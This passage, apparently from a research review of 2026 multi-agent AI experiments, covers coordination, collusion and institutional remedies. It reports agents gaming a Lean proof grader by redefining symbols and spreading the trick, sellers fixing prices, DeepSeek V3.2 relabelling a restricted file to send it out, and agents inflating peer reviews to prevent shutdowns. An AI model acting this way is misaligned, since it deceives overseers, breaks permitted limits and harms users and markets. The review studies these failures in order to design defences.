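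The researchers created the conflict and gave every agent full control of the shared machine, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents fight in ordinary use. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found milder problems in simulations of everyday tasks, such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, much as the winner of the language contest did.

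### Sharing code by staying apart

Anthropic also tested agents with a common goal. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted changes to the game's code as pull requests, which took effect once merged. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs.

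The newer models did this mainly by keeping out of one another's files. Anthropic measured how much code each agent shared. If $p_{if}$ is the proportion of file $f$ that agent $i$ wrote, the score works out as

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_f p_{if}\,(1-p_{if})}{\sum_f p_{if}}$$

An agent that works only on its own files scores 0. One that writes 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, so a small edit to another agent's file earns only a low score. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low. Only Sonnet 5 scored relatively high and merged most of its changes, but its games were also bad.

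Appointing one agent as chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that this agent had no real power, such as the ability to cancel work. Paliskara and colleagues found that a designated leader, combined with clearly stated priorities, did help when agents shared a budget. A leader may be more useful when agents have to divide a scarce resource.

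Working together was easier when agents didn't depend on one another's results. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the forum group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its finds were outside the directories the separate agents had been told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the forum group mostly found different ones.

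### Identical choices in a queue and a market

Copies of one model often make the same choice without discussing it. When 30 agents started on the game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. Matching names are harmless, but identical choices can exhaust a shared resource.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job. This is a social dilemma, because an agent may get ahead by sending requests more often, but the system clogs up when all the agents do so. A mixed group might have included some agents that waited. Anthropic suggests that a forum for agreeing on rules could help, depending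 on the agents' instructions and model.

Anthropic then had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with the same costs and instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct messages, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion without a competitive price for comparison, like the one in the earlier GPT-4 experiment, because sellers with identical products and costs would also end up at the same price under fierce competition.

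### Unreliable informants and unshared facts

The agents in the language conflict were too suspicious of one another. Anthropic ran two further tests on when agents should trust what others tell them.

In one test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better.

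The other test required an agent to persuade a group that was about to make a mistake. Four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only some of them knew the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models, tested in 400 episodes each, did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the problem wasn't too hard. The groups failed because the agents didn't mention the decisive facts or didn't give them enough weight.

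Making agents more sceptical in general would help them resist the liar, but a lone agent with the right answer could find it even harder to convince the others. Anthropic points out that people deal with this partly through reputation and courts. These agents had no record of who had been reliable.

### The race for 71 proofs

On 3 September, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to tbreak, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same weights and core instructions but different invented mathematical specialities. They were to act as colleagues at a scientific conference and prove 71 statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The problems ranged from easy exercises to open questions.

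Clark writes in *Import AI 472* that the agents could communicate through a public board, private messages and a shared library that stored every accepted proof. They could also report bugs or grievances to the organisers. Their instructions banned cheating and warned that "any attempt to bypass verification will be detected". The grader looked for a short list of forbidden commands, checked that the problem's text was unchanged, and confirmed that Lean accepted the file, but it did not check whether the statement still meant the same thing.

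The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck on a fault in the grader, found a way around it, and noticed a larger weakness. It could make a problem's statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in it, without changing the text. This is like proving a hard claim about prime numbers by first redefining "prime". Over the next 27 minutes, agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems this way.

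The method spread through the shared library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents looking for good techniques found the fake proofs, worked out how they had passed, and saved the method in their own reference files. Prover-theta also recorded it in its memory for future runs. Like the stored mistakes in Xiong and colleagues' tests, one agent's fake proof became an example for others to copy.

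Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four roles:

| Role | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned, reported or protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

14% of all the agents cheated, but only 38% knew about the trick, so more than a third of those that could have cheated did. The roles overlap a little, since some converts also submitted suggestions for fixing the grader.

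### Why hesitant agents gave in

Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could lose hours of possible work to a fake that took moments. Let $q$ be the chance that a problem is still open when an honest proof is ready, and $r$ the chance that the organisers reject a fake one. An agent that cares only about credit will cheat when

$$1 - r > q$$

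At first, the ban made $r$ seem close to 1. Prover-mu feared losing all credit until it saw fake proofs enter the library, and then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Meanwhile, $q$ was falling. If the 34 problems disappeared at a steady rate and in random order, an honest proof that took 10 minutes had a 63% chance of arriving in time, and one that took 20 minutes had a 26% chance. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheats "with math alone" but started cheating after others took the problems it was working on. Another prover that had started cheating wrote, as it watched the problems run out, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

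The converts mention both pressures in their reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than the timing, though still imperfect. Credit alone can't explain why they converted, because the whistleblowers faced the same shrinking pool and outnumbered the converts by nearly five to one.

### Why the protests failed

Prover-beta examined the library, told three colleagues that they had been "swindled", filed reports and stopped working until somebody restored the rules. Prover-rho confirmed in a private test that the flaw worked, but refused to submit a fake proof. It warned the others on the public board, reported the flaw and quit. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

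Nobody read these reports until the run was over, and the agents couldn't remove fake proofs from the library, dispute a result or penalise a colleague. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents had standards but no means of enforcing them. A person reading the reports would also have had less than half an hour to understand a subtle flaw and stop the run. When Prover-rho posted its public message, it said that all the problems had already been solved with the trick, so there were none left to protect.

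The researchers draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. They argue that fixing a grader's flaws one by one would never end, and that agents need ways to resolve disputes and impose gradually increasing penalties. Still, checking that a proof matched the original statement, as some agents proposed, would have blocked this trick. Penalties imposed by agents would also carry risks. In the AI Village's sabotage game, the group voted out an innocent agent because of the spacing in its code.

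Giving one agent responsibility for safety might work better than relying on volunteers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) studied teams of agents that built software or wrote consulting proposals, and found that agents checked for safety problems less often in a team than alone. When problems arose, agents in teams were also more likely to ignore them or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Appointing a safety lead made the teams do as well as a single agent.

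### Why agents policed one another here

In the July incident at OpenAI, no agent in the transcripts alerted a human. The DeepMind agents did so without being asked, but the two groups differed in almost every respect that might matter.

| Condition | OpenAI's July agents | Anthropic's three agents | DeepMind's 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of others' misconduct | Could help the whole group | Blocked the agent's own task | Took credit the agent might have earned |
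| Approved way to talk | None | None | Board, messages and library |
| Way to reach staff | None that agents found | Notes in project files | Feedback channel, unread during the run |
| Rule against cheating | Warned that other methods would fail | None reported | Explicit ban |
| Model | Mostly an internal OpenAI model | Several Claude models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Appeals to people | None in the transcripts | Some, number not reported | Several formal reports |

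Both tbreak and The Next Web write that the split between cheats and whistleblowers recurred in independent DeepMind runs. It was therefore not just chance, but repeating the same conditions can't show which of them led to the split.

The library let honest agents see the fraud, and the approved board gave them somewhere to object. But the July agents could also read about one another's plans on their own board, and they mostly joined in. Jones found that a group chat and mutual criticism did not reliably make teams safer. An approved forum may also matter because of who uses it. DeepMind put all 100 agents on its platform, while the July board attracted agents that were already looking for unofficial help, and an agent that disapproved could have stayed away without leaving a record.

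The Next Web goes further and argues that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the scrutiny. The evidence doesn't support the first claim. Prover-theta would still have cheated, but most of the others apparently learned the trick from the library and would otherwise have had to find the flaw themselves.

**A feedback channel.** One July agent considered telling someone and concluded that there was no user to notify. The DeepMind agents had an address for complaints and used it, so having a channel is the most plausible explanation for their formal reports. It doesn't explain why agents also warned their colleagues or stopped working. A channel also isn't necessary for agents to seek help, since Anthropic's agents asked for human help in project files. Running the DeepMind experiment without the channel would show whether the same agents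 still looked for a way to report.

**The explicit ban** gave whistleblowers a rule to cite and a reason to think the organisers would care. Some agents (24%) knew about the trick and refused to use it, and nobody has reported a run without the ban for comparison, so The Next Web's conclusion that the ban "failed entirely" is unproven. The ban clearly became less effective once agents saw others break it without consequences. The July agents also expected a check for cheating, so they looked for ways around it.

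Gemini 3.1 Pro may object to cheating more readily than OpenAI's research model, which had been trained for persistence and collaboration. However, Fortune (2026) describes experiments on seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, which suggest that agents supervising other agents may inflate those agents' reviews to save them from being shut down. This is some evidence against a general tendency of Gemini models to report their peers, but the comparison is loose because the experiments tested different models and the stakes for the colleague were much higher.

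The model also can't explain why agents with identical weights ended up on opposite sides. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour might spread to many copies of a model at once, as choices often did among Anthropic's agents. The DeepMind agents had different specialities and saw different things at different times, which may have been enough to divide them. Giving many copies the same history up to the moment they discover a fake proof would show how much of the split came from context and how much from chance.

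**Rivalry.** The DeepMind whistleblowers were also losing, and every fake proof removed a problem they might have solved. In July, by contrast, a way past the scorer would have helped every agent on the board. Prover-phi's demand to reopen the problems would have upheld the rules, but it would also have served prover-phi's own interests. Prover-rho is harder to explain this way, because it had a working trick and could have claimed credit if it had acted early enough. Giving every agent credit for each valid proof it submits, even if another agent submitted one first, would remove most of the rivalry while leaving the ban, the forum and the model unchanged. If the whistleblowers then fell silent, their protests in the original runs were probably more about losing than about cheating.

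## Late 2026: Changing the memory or the rules

DeepMind's whistleblowers could see the cheating but had no way to stop it. Developers can respond to such failures by training models that cheat less. They can also keep the same model and change what its memory stores, who can read its messages, and what happens when it breaks a rule.

### Memory entries with a history

Most memory systems store little more than the text of a claim. Ding and colleagues propose that each entry also record who permitted its use, which users and tasks it applies to, how it may change, where it came from, which decisions it has influenced and when. They also propose labeling each entry as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. An agent can then treat its own observations differently from another agent's report, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends.

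Software can also check entries before it saves them. In *BetaMem* (2026), a memory design for agents that act in the physical world, the agent can only propose an entry, with its source and evidence. Each accepted entry includes the period in which it holds. Feedback on a decision can't rewrite the memory directly. That restriction might have slowed down Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, which began handing out refunds after a single high rating.

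Another option is to limit which files an agent may rewrite. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts OpenClaw's files into identity, knowledge and skills. Skills probably need the strictest limits, because they can contain code that runs on the owner's machine without any model reading it. Identity files go into every prompt, so an owner might want to approve each change to them but let the agent write its daily notes freely. The owner would then have to read each request, and the agent would adapt more slowly. File limits would not have stopped the harmful "constitution" in *Agents of Chaos*, because it changed outside the agent's own files.

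### A false note passes through

Suppose Alice lost her administrator role on Monday. On Tuesday one agent, working from an old chat, tells a second agent that she is an administrator. This invented example uses the fields described above.

1. The second agent proposes the note "Alice is an administrator". The harness checks that the message exists and that the wording matches, and saves the note as an unconfirmed report that expires in seven days and can't authorise anything. The false note gets through, because the check establishes only that somebody said it.
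2. Two more agents copy the note. Each copy keeps the identifier of the original message, so the harness counts one source and not three.
3. Alice asks for access to the payroll system. Because the note can't authorise this, the agent looks her up in the staff directory, finds that she is an ordinary user, and refuses.
4. The agent reports the contradiction, and a reviewer marks the note as false. The harness follows the links to both copies and corrects them. It also finds that one agent has already emailed Alice a confidential document, which nobody can take back.

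The labels prevented three copies of a false note from looking like three confirmations, and they led the agent to a better source. If the second agent had saved the claim as its own observation, or if the directory had been out of date as well, Alice would probably have got access.

### What a record of origin is worth

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides the best measurement of such a record. An agent at one organisation holds a restricted file and needs a specialist to finish a task. It can use an internal specialist, ask for approval to use an outside one, or send the file out without permission. Using the outside specialist is worth 10 points without permission and 9 with approval, while using the internal one is worth between 2 and 10. Each row below covers 384 episodes, split among four models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

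| Rule | Violations | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Software that checks the original permission | 0% | 95.6% |

The software that read the current label failed 22 times, all in episodes where reformatting or relabelling the file changed that label to "allowed". In one episode, DeepSeek V3.2 saw that the policy blocked the outside route, relabelled the file and sent it out. The software that read the original permission stopped every such attempt. It blocked agents in 51 episodes, and in 44 of those the agents then finished the task by a permitted route.

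Both measures that reached zero violations raised the number of tasks completed within the rules. But sending the file without permission also completes the task, and when those cases are counted, agents completed about 378 tasks without rules, 365 with the detailed written rule and 367 with the check on the original permission. The average value of the work fell by 17% with the written rule and by about 10% with the check, partly because the total without rules includes points from violations. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Only one agent made decisions in each episode, so the test shows how well a restriction survives a change of format but provides little evidence about groups.

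Evidence on the other memory measures is thinner. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) found that using the recorded links between events improved retrieval slightly but consistently, mostly when the evidence was spread over several events. The histories were synthetic, and the paper warns that retrieving exact histories can expose private data. Keeping doubts attached to claims worked well in Kwon's tests, where the word "probably" stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from wrongly granting access, though the same word would presumably have denied access to a real administrator if the agent had nothing else to check.

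Expiry and repair have received much less attention. Ding and colleagues found many systems that grant or check permissions but almost none that let them lapse, and only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offer any way to undo the effects of a bad record. They also point out an unresolved conflict. A log that no one can alter makes it possible to trace a false note but hard to honour a person's request to delete their data.

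### Which failure, which remedy

Better memory doesn't help when agents remember correctly and still work against each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into three kinds.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Earlier example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Conflicting changes to the fantasy game | Communication, conventions, modelling other agents |
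| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Three agents porting one program to three languages | Building trust, incentives, rules for agents |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Vending-machine cartels | Detecting and disrupting collusion |

The same measure can therefore help in one case and do harm in another. A shared channel would help agents building a game together, and it might let agents with contradictory orders discover the misunderstanding sooner. But when Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, the sellers used it to fix minimum prices. The July agents at OpenAI are closest to collusion, since their goals were compatible and their cooperation itself was unwanted.

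### Bans, fines and caps

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared no rules, a written ban on collusion and enforced penalties in a simulated market. Two firms each chose how much of two products to make and couldn't message each other. Collusion meant dividing the market, with each firm taking one product. Each condition had 90 runs, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and mixed pairs of them.

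Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the ban and 6% with penalties. The difference between the ban and no rules is small enough to be chance, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100% of a round's profit, and ended in temporary suspension. Firms could earn their way back by competing again. The idea is that collusion stops paying when

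$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding, $p$ is the chance that the monitor catches it, and $S$ is the expected penalty. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the monitor catches one case in four, the penalty has to be at least $400.

Total profits were 16% lower with penalties than without rules, partly because of the fines. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and penalised firms in 81 of the 90 runs, so it was constantly correcting behaviour as well as deterring it. The monitor and the study's measure of collusion both relied on firm specialisation and market concentration, so the results could also miss any form of collusion that the monitor missed. Firms also received a notice about their status every round, and a version with notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

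A written rule worked perfectly with the restricted file but barely at all in this market. The file rule covered the exact loophole, relabelling, and offered a permitted alternative worth almost as much. In the market, obeying the ban meant giving up profit round after round. Written rules may be enough when agents lose little by obeying them, but these experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

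Gradual penalties also limit the harm from mistaken accusations. Suppose a monitor wrongly accuses an honest agent in 1% of rounds. If the others respond to any accusation by never cooperating again, cooperation has only a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of lasting 100 rounds. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) instead describes penalties that grow with the number of past violations, so a first error brings little more than a warning. But penalties deter only agents that remember them or whose owners respond. For other agents, *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for shared knowledge bases, uses containment, such as limiting how often an agent can act.

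A hard cap doesn't depend on deterrence. In Borah's game, GPT-5 as the all-powerful "king" emptied the shared pool within two to four rounds. When the rules limited it to $30 a round, the pool lasted all twelve rounds. But caps can have side effects. In a second experiment by Abdullah X, four agents requested shares of a computing budget, with a cap of 30 units each. Among agents that needed less than 30 units and aimed to maximise everyone's welfare, 2 of 256 requested exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, and 16 of 256 did when it was visible. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero.

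Agents may be poor at imposing such limits on themselves. In Rehm's version of the lake, agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. *Internal vs. External* (2026) found that agents deliberating on their own constitution avoided penalties for members, while an outside optimiser produced a rule that punished free riders. The agents wrote one rule that included "automatic" adjustments, but no software carried them out.

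### Identity, openness and appeals

Penalties also require knowing whom to penalise, because a suspended agent could otherwise return under a new name. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues that the law must first tie an agent to a responsible person or company, much as banks verify their customers. Good training can't replace this link. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aligning an agent does not assure the people it deals with that a human will answer for an illegal act. The July agents' signatures did not show who was responsible for each agent.

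A channel can be auditable without being open to every agent. Anthropic's sellers used a public list to match one another's prices, so in a market it may be better if staff can read everything and competitors can't. *Deliberative Curation* hides votes so that agents don't copy one another, and rewards dissenters who turn out to be right. These measures might have helped the AI Village agent that spotted a saboteur and then apologised for doing so.

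People also need a way to dispute what agents decide. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. Often they won't know they have grounds to complain. Baronchelli describes a week-long market in which Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $38 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, yet people with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger one did.

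### SCARCE: institutions that nobody designed

Agents may also add their own rules to the ones they receive. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents rebuild programs from their executables, each with its own 25-minute deadline. The agents could run code on only one shared machine, so they had to negotiate for time. In each round, an agent stated the queue position it wanted, how long it needed and how many of its 1,000 credits it would bid. It could then message others privately before all five voted on the order. The instructions told them to decide mainly by the bids. A run covered up to four programs.

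Agents running on recent models added reciprocity, reputations and standing agreements to take turns. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. Some gave up a better slot to keep an earlier promise, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". With Claude Opus 5, concern for reputation appeared in 30% of rounds and reciprocity in 19%. Neither appeared with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, which mostly relied on ordinary scheduling rules such as putting the shortest job first.

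With GLM-5.3, agents formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they had memory and in none when they didn't. Agents without memory couldn't honour a deal they had forgotten, but they could still propose one, so they apparently didn't try to make lasting agreements that nobody would remember.

Some of these institutions were unfair. Coalitions shut out agents with equally good claims in 2% of rounds with Opus 5 and 6% with GLM-5.2. Taking turns looks like sensible scheduling to the agents, but to the auctioneer it resembles bid rotation, a familiar form of collusion. Models that formed more relationships also sent more private messages, although this is only a correlation. Some alliances later collapsed into bidding wars.

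"Unprompted" needs some qualification, since the harness supplied private messages, votes and a report on negotiation strategy after each program. These features encouraged bargaining but did not suggest particular norms. Language models classified the behaviour. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these institutions helped the agents finish more work than a central scheduler.

### Better models or better environments?

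Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that safety depends on the world agents share. Well-behaved agents can still behave badly as a group, and any open environment will contain agents that somebody trained badly or deliberately trained to misbehave. If the environment rewards those agents, the restrained ones lose out. Claude Opus 5.5's result in *OpenSocialJax* is consistent with this, since it earned far less among models that left the work to others than among copies of itself. Hammond and colleagues add that agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still conflict because the users want different things.

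The case for concentrating on models is that better training would prevent most failures before any rule was needed. In the same simulation with the same incentives, Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels that Opus 5 had proposed. Liu and colleagues restored cooperation by fine-tuning a model on forward-looking reasoning, though they tested it only among copies of that model. Bariach and Law accept that safer agents make the whole environment safer, so the disagreement is about how much would still go wrong if every company trained its own models well. This disagreement matters most where agents from different companies interact, because no single developer can retrain them all.

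Another objection is that giving agents channels makes collusion easier, and the private price agreements and SCARCE's coalitions support it. But the July agents built a message board even though they had been given no channels, and Fish and colleagues' pricing agents kept prices high without communicating. If agents do collude through a monitored channel, there is at least a record. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms, arguing that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That would rule out a repeat of July, but SCARCE's coalitions needed only five agents, and dividing the market took only two.

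Few experiments vary both the model and the rules. Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, did so in 33,924 games with seven models. Three agents had to contribute enough resources together to reach a target, and one of five rules decided who dropped out if they fell short. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents lost by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the model could matter as much. When the agents voted on who dropped out, losses ranged from 8% with GPT-4.1 nano to 76% with GPT-5.1. Removing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the most dangerous for four of the other models. A rule that works well with one model may therefore need retesting when the developer switches to another.
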